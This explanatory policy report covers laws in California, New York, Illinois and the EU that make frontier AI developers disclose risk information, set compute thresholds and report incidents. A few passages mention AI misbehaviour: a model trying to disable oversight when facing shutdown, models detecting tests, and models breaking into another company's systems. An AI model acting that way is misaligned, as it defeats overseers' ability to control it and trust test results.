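# Duties to share risk information, and fines for breaking them, in the regulation of frontier AI developers

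## What is a duty to share risk information, and why do governments want one?

A duty to share risk information is a legal obligation on a company to tell the government, the public or both what it knows about the dangers of its products. Such duties are common in other industries. In the United States, for example, carmakers must report safety defects and aircraft operators must report incidents to federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that impose similar duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

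A frontier model is a type of foundation model, so its developer trains it on broad data and people can use it for very different tasks, such as writing software or analysing scientific results. Training one takes so much computing power and money that few firms attempt it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts about five to eight companies covered by California's law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

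### The laws in outline

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety documents and to report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

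Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state AI law to require independent audits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Some of its duties begin on 1 January 2027, but those on safety frameworks and audits do not begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The EU AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission explains that the Act set enforcement to begin one year later, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules against these providers since 2 August 2026.

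No US federal law imposes a comparable duty, and the Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which had touched on the subject. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine argue that the three state laws already amount to a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as in the rest of the country.

### What developers know and outsiders do not

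A developer learns things about a model that nobody else can. Its staff test the model for dangerous abilities before release and see the raw results. They use it inside the company while the public has no access to it, and they find out which safeguards fail. Outsiders see only the released model and what the company chooses to publish about it.

Companies have voluntarily disclosed some risks that they could have kept to themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives several examples. OpenAI disclosed that its o1 model, when led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, tried to disable the oversight mechanism in 5% of cases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stronger safeguards it reserves for models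 that could help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only Anthropic could have issued that warning, because the next model had not yet been released.

Disclosure of this sort has been patchy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers in 2024. On average, they received 47% for openness about risks, 31% about the measures they take against those risks, and 15% about what happens once people use the models. Outside researchers can fill only part of the gap. They can test a released model, but many companies' terms of service forbid safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection to do it.

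General US law does not close the gap either. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained for Reuters in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through, made a similar complaint about Europe. He said the EU learned from a corporate blog post that OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, as 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

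Disclosure duties are limited because a company can share only what it has found out. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a developer's own results may understate the danger. If they do, a government that received every document the developer holds would underestimate the danger too.

### The case for collecting evidence first

SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a more demanding bill. Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on what to do instead, and Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting California Report in June 2025.

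Their argument starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term from an earlier international scientific report. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may make rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave it unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. Experts disagree too widely about how much time is left for their estimates to settle the matter. Some think the danger from AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control is decades away, while others think large-scale harm could come within months.

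Bommasani and colleagues propose that legislatures choose their first rules for the evidence those rules will produce. A legislature can require developers to disclose test results without first deciding which safeguards work or whether the pessimists are right, and it will have more evidence when it next takes up the question. This appeals to people who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy, which probably explains much of the idea's political success. The approach assumes that there will be time to use the evidence and that somebody will use it. Some scholars doubt the second assumption and speak of "transparency washing", the pursuit of disclosure as a substitute for change. Bommasani and colleagues accept this concern and answer that governments need a concrete plan for analysing what they receive.

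The report supports compulsory disclosure with examples from the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The truth came out largely through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, and ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections speculative.

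The paper does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency. The cases are better evidence for the narrower point that a company with a product to sell and private knowledge of its risks has a reason to keep quiet, and that its silence can harm the public for decades. The AI case looks harder in one respect, because independent scientists could study smokers without the tobacco companies' help but cannot study an unreleased model without the developer's.

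California's legislature gave the more modest reason that, although the major developers had begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Critics feared that such duties would burden developers and hold back innovation, and Governor Hochul objected that New York's original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

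The California Report calls its approach "trust but verify". Scott Singer, one of its two lead writers, was also lead writer of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *Trust but Verify* describes a division of labour in which the state trusts companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Several people worked on both documents, so the Carnegie study should not count as independent support for the California Report. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at Cal OES.

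So far California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, but it requires no outside audit. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and conclude that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

### Four instruments

Governments can get risk information from a developer in four ways, which differ in who starts the process and who can read the information.

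**Publication** lets anyone read the information. SB 53 requires the largest developers to post a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit severe risks, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure in many cases because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm, and agencies have limited staff. But some details would help attackers or competitors, so SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

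**Confidential standing disclosure** goes to an agency on a schedule, or at a set point in a model's development, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In California, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public has no right to see these summaries. In the EU, a provider has to inform the Commission once it learns that its model ranks, or will rank, among the most advanced. The case for secrecy is that key details of a safety system often ought to stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point in arguing for independent auditors. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the agency has understood what it received.

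The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes **incident reporting** as formally notifying a public authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It contrasts this with "information sharing", the ongoing and usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), NIST's slides for a May workshop, draws the same distinction. With incident reporting, the agency does not have to know what to ask, but the legislature has to define in advance which events count, and an alarming event outside that definition triggers no report.

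**Answers on demand** are disclosures that a developer must make when the regulator asks for them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require documents and information from a provider and obtain access to a model to evaluate it, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. SB 53 gives Cal OES no such power. The power to request information lets a regulator look into matters the legislature did not foresee, but the regulator must already know enough to ask useful questions.

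These instruments differ from a licence, which is the state's permission to build or sell something. No agency in California has to approve a frontier model before release. New York comes closer to licensing, because the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, so filing it registers the company without any assessment of the model's safety.

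A duty to share risk information is also separate from liability, which determines who pays when a product injures someone. SB 53 allows a fine for a missing report even if nobody was hurt. The RAISE Act expressly creates no right for private people to sue over violations.

Duties to share risk information are harder to separate from safety standards, which are rules about how safe a product must be. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely and to have protections in place before training began. The legislature left both requirements out of SB 53, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Yet SB 53 also makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own published framework, so a company that includes a safety standard in its framework is legally bound by it, at least until it revises the document. The EU goes further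 and requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which is a safety duty separate from their duties to inform.

### What counts as catastrophic

Much of the state laws' reach depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". In SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the storage, use or deployment of the model, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

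- more than 50 people dead or seriously injured; or
- property losses or damage above $1 billion.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: (1) gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or (3) evades the control of its developer or user.

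The statute excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. New York and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition.

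Summaries of the law are often imprecise about this definition. Brookings gives the human threshold as more than fifty deaths, but serious injuries count as well. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the weapons, crime and loss-of-control clauses as alternatives to the casualty and damage figures, but the statute requires both one of the clauses and one of the figures to be met. A model that escapes its developer's control therefore creates a catastrophic risk in the legal sense only if harm on that scale is also foreseeable. Under the wording of the second clause, a billion-dollar cyberattack does not count if a human criminal directs the model throughout. Ten thousand small frauds do not count either, whatever their total damage, because no single incident reaches the threshold.

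## Which developers have to report?

Lawmakers can base the duty to report on the computation used to train a model, the size of the company, or what the model can do. The three US state laws combine computation with company size. The EU AI Act defines its top category by capability, but in practice it relies on computation to identify the models in it.

### The thresholds

In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. The California text, which AGORA reproduces, also covers a company that has begun training a model and intends to use that much computation. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so a small laboratory qualifies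 if it belongs to a company with that much revenue.

The EU has two computation thresholds and no revenue test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

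| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (US states) | Trains a model above 10^26 operations | Basic report at each release; incident reports; no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Large frontier developer (US states) | Also has revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; registration in New York and Illinois; yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |
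| Provider of a general-purpose model (EU) | Usually above 10^23 operations | Technical documentation; copyright policy; public summary of training content |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk (EU) | Presumed above 10^25 operations | All of the EU duties above, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, serious incident reports and cybersecurity |

The basic report that the US states require from smaller frontier developers contains little about danger. It gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. Smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

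New York originally based its upper tier on spending. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such training, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The later amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A company that has raised billions from investors but sells little would have been a large developer under the spending test. Under the revenue test, it has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes the threshold, however capable its model is.

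### A worked example

Engineers usually estimate training computation with a simple formula:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these active parameters.

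Take a model with 2 × 10^11 (200 billion) active parameters and 2 × 10^13 (20 trillion) training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

This is more than twice the EU threshold but about a quarter of the American one. With one trillion active parameters and the same text, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds both. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens reaches the EU threshold at about 83 billion active parameters and the American one at about 830 billion.

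The state laws also count the operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to the original model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. If the developer of the smaller model above used another 8 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.04 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model. The European Commission likewise treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as work on the same model, so a new version does not reset the count.

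The rules differ when one company modifies another's model. In the EU, the second company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one-third of the computation that trained the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For the 2.4 × 10^25 model, that means more than 8 × 10^24 operations. If the original poses systemic risk, the modifier then takes on all the systemic-risk duties. For other models, it has to document only its own changes. California's definition appears to cover only developers that themselves used more than 10^26 operations, which would exclude nearly all modifiers. Both rules leave a gap because a company can remove a model's safeguards with far less computation than either threshold.

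### How a provider notifies the EU or contests its status

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will meet it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The provider reports the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how it estimated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as it develops the model.

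When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. It can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that even a model with strong safeguards has risks that need managing. The duties continue while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

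The states have no comparable procedure. A company decides for itself whether it has crossed 10^26 operations, and California does not require it to announce the result. New York and Illinois make large developers register and will publish lists of those that do, but a company that wrongly believed itself exempt would not appear on them.

### Does training computation track danger?

The European Commission itself calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Four developments weaken the link.

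Better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, for example, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 6 × 10^25 next year. That is below the state laws' threshold, so a company that built an equally capable model then would have no duties under those laws.

The laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but they give each one the same weight as an operation used in training on existing text. A comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's programming or planning, so two models with the same total number of operations may differ widely in ability.

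Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. A student with 20 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens needs only 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the American threshold, but may acquire much of its teacher's skill. The state laws do not specify whether the teacher's computation counts towards the student's total. The Commission's broad definition of a model may cover a company that distils its own system, but it is harder to apply to a rival that trains a model on the system's public answers.

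Finally, developers and users can use more computation when they run a model, which does not change its training total. A model that works on a problem for hours, or runs as many copies at once, can do things that it cannot do in a single quick answer.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because as computing gets cheaper, more developers cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on updating the EU threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own firms, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The following February, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note reported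 in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had still not committed to a change, even though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

The American threshold is ten times higher and covers fewer companies, though their number could rise rapidly by 2030, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. In New York, a new office can update that state's definitions itself, according to KPMG.

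Defenders of the computation test reply that it is practical. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, so it knows its duties in advance and can tell the regulator about a model before anyone can use it. A single number is also easy to check against a threshold. The test also spares small firms, because training runs this large are expensive. New York's 2025 bill gives a sense of the cost, since it paired 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in computing costs.

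But outsiders cannot easily check the figure. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, had to use third-party estimates to conclude that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were below California's threshold. California's annual review must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

The computation test is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must talk to a regulator early, but a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. Including a harmless model only creates some paperwork for its developer. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, because there may then be no report. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in SB 53, where it found that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional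 legislation may be needed at that time". For now, California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents that involve models below the threshold.

### Capability tests and designation

Regulators could instead measure ability directly. The AI Act already provides for this, since a model belongs in the top category if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". But a regulator can test a model only once it exists, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Regulators also need agreed tests, and the note that LexisNexis described postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Japan has not yet set its own performance threshold, while South Korea has adopted a computation threshold.

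The EU standard could also stop covering models that are still dangerous. The European Commission expects the bar to rise as the best models improve, which keeps the category small. But a model that counted as highly capable in 2024 might then not count in 2026, even if it can still help someone build a weapon.

A regulator may also be able to designate a model that the general rule misses. The Commission can place a model below 10^25 operations in the top category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that category. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation could cover a powerful distilled model, but only if the Commission or the panel learns about it from another source, because its provider would not yet have to report it. The state laws have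 no designation procedure.

### Open weights, universities, foreign firms and unreleased models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The state laws do not exempt these models. The laws define deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes offering it for download. The EU exempts developers of some open-source models from its documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. Incident reporting works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model may never discover an incident.

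New York exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that California has no such exemption. The Illinois General Assembly's bill doesn't have one either. The difference has little effect today. When preparing its guidelines, the European Commission found several research models from academic groups and non-profits that had used less than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold. But a university that trained a frontier model could easily count as a large developer, since many big universities take in more than $500 million a year.

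Foreign developers are covered if their models reach the market. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and a provider outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. A developer whose model other firms build into their products can avoid the duties by explicitly excluding the EU market, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law sets no territorial limit, so it may apply to developers elsewhere, Morrison Foerster notes.

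The EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally, because its definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The state laws apply from the start of training, whether or not the developer ever releases the model. Large developers must cover internal use in both their frameworks and their confidential summaries to the state. But developers have to publish a report only when they deploy a model, and letting an outside firm evaluate it does not count as deployment. A smaller frontier developer that uses its model only internally therefore has to report little to the state beyond critical safety incidents.

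## What must a developer disclose before anything goes wrong?

Standing disclosures are those a developer owes on a schedule or at a model's release, even if nothing has gone wrong. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a published safety framework, often redacted, among the measures that recur in US and international rules. The regimes differ mainly in who reads the documents. The US states rely mostly on publication, while in the EU the fullest documents go to the regulator.

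| Disclosure | Where | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three states | The public | In California and New York, yearly review and changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All three states | The public | At or before a model's release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | All three states | A state agency, in confidence | Every three months; California allows another reasonable schedule |
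| Registration | New York, Illinois | A state agency, which publishes a list of filers | Every two years in New York |
| Independent audit | Illinois | The public and the state, in redacted form | Yearly from 2028 |
| Technical documentation | EU | The AI Office | On request |
| Framework and model report | EU, under the Code of Practice | The AI Office | Before or at a model's release, then updates |

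### California's three documents

The official text of the law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists ten subjects for the safety framework. A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
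- applying safeguards according to the results;
- reviewing those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
- protecting the weights (parameters) of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
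- governing itself so that staff carry out these processes; and
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The statute lists the subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer decide the content. For example, a developer must explain how it sets its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a weaker commitment up to a month after the developer adopted it.

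A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report contains basic product information, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far third parties took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. The statute requires these summaries only from large developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes them as a duty of all frontier developers. A developer can include everything in its system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model.

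The law does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much detail a summary must contain. A company can publish the report at the moment of release, so the law gives no one time to object beforehand.

The third document is a confidential summary of risks from internal use, which the developer sends to Cal OES, usually every three months. The statute requires a summary of "any assessment" of those risks, but this clause does not itself require the developer to carry one out. The framework partly compensates, because it must explain how the developer assesses risks from internal use, and the developer must follow it. Cal OES still receives only a summary, which may arrive months after the developer finished the assessment.

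### Publishing a plan, following it and describing it truthfully

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a certain level until safeguards are ready. A large developer breaks the duty to publish if it never posts the framework, and the duty to comply if it posts the framework but then releases an untested model. If it also announces that it ran the test, it has made a false statement. The state can seek a fine for each violation. The 2026 complaint about OpenAI concerns the duty to comply, because it alleges that the company omitted a risk assessment it had promised.

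How much that duty requires depends on the developer's own wording. If a developer writes in its framework only that it "may consider" a test, it can skip the test without breaking a promise. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since precise commitments create more legal risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

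The ban on false statements covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk, although only large developers face fines. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could cover a blog post or an interview, because it is not limited to the documents that the law requires. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that reported a wrong conclusion from a sound test would probably be exempt.

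A company can meet all three duties and still release a dangerous model if its framework permits the release and it describes the risks honestly. The New York legislature's 2025 bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains.

### What a developer may leave out

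California lets a developer redact trade secrets, security-sensitive passages, and whatever another law requires it to withhold. It is easy to defend redacting the exact questions in a biological weapons test, because publishing them could help an attacker and would also let developers train models to pass. It is harder to see why a company would need to hide the score at which it would stop a release.

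The developer makes these decisions itself. SB 53 provides for no review of the redactions and does not require the developer to send Cal OES the full text. The unredacted copy the developer must keep could help the Attorney General in a later lawsuit, but it does not help an official who wants to understand the risk now.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal contract that required secrecy could therefore keep some information from the state altogether, and the clause does not require the developer to tell California that it is withholding information.

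### Ownership filings in New York and audits in Illinois

New York requires the same kind of framework and transparency report as California. Its large developers send quarterly summaries of internal risks to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster.

They must also register with that office and disclose their owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the preceding five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%, so the list may well be empty. The company must also give the addresses of its headquarters and each office in the state, and name three contacts. It must file again every two years, or sooner if its ownership or anything else material changes, and pay a share of the programme's costs.

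New York officials learn from the filing who controls the company and whom to call in an emergency. California officials would have to find this out themselves. New York's office can also add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so it could demand more without a new statute if the risk summaries are too thin.

Illinois also requires large developers to register and to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. According to KPMG, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed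 and for five years afterwards.

California considered a similar rule. The vetoed SB 1047 included annual independent audits, but the legislature left them out of SB 53.

The Illinois audit checks whether a company meets the law's framework requirements, not whether the framework is good enough. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the first check "compliance assurance" and the second "adequacy assurance". A company that follows a weak framework could pass a compliance check every year. The blueprint would have the government set minimum standards and always judge adequacy itself, because that judgement is a decision about how much risk the public should bear.

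An audit firm that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep that developer happy. The blueprint would pass all fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from any one developer, and rotate auditors. It would also have government examiners do all the checking at first, on the ground that no healthy market in independent AI auditors exists yet. Illinois is in effect relying on a usable market existing by 2028.

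### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act sets out its standing disclosure duties in two articles. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with exemptions for some open-source models. The provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. This includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data, the computation used and the energy consumed. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office on request, but does not have to submit it on a schedule. It must also give firms that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content.

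Article 55 additionally requires providers of models with systemic risk to take steps such as evaluating the models and mitigating their risks, but it gives few details of what providers must show the AI Office to prove that they have done so. Those details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

Providers that sign the code's safety and security chapter commit themselves to sending the AI Office two documents:

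- **A framework**, which describes how the provider assesses and mitigates systemic risks, at what level it considers them acceptable, and who in the company is responsible. The provider must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of its model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.
- **A model report**, which applies the framework to a particular model. It describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have it by the time of release, although a provider acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, a provider must update the report at least every six months.

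Unlike a Californian transparency report, the model report has to justify the provider's decision to release the model, not just list tests and results. The AI Office also sees passages that a company would redact for the public, unless national security law forbids it. The public may see less than in California, however, because signatories have to publish summaries of the two documents only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

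The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A provider that refuses to sign the code still has the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the differences, and warns that the provider may receive more requests for information. In practice the code is therefore a benchmark even for Meta, which did not sign it, but Meta can argue for a different way of meeting each duty.

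### How informative are the frameworks?

The most detailed evidence on the frameworks' content comes from a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, which scored the frameworks of 12 companies. All 12 had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

The researchers drew 65 criteria from risk management practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Under one criterion, a framework had to state the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological risks. A framework received 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it covered the subject moderately well but left important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers scored the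 frameworks first, two others checked all the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for each of the 780 scores.

The overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind received 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%.

The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 50% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 10% and 75%, their averages are 25% and 42.5%. The peer ceiling is the average of 50% and 75%, or 62.5%. For the real companies it was 54%, three times the median score.

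| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap, which should also be the easiest to close because other industries already know how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Even the highest scores for analysis were low, which suggests a harder problem, because the best frameworks offer other companies little to copy.

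Some of the gaps directly affect what a government can learn. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test, so an outsider could not tell when a model had exceeded the company's limit. No company committed to a process for finding entirely new kinds of risk. Several measured their risks relative to those of competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the industry. Some commitments had also weakened without a clear explanation. For instance, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out, and the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack abilities.

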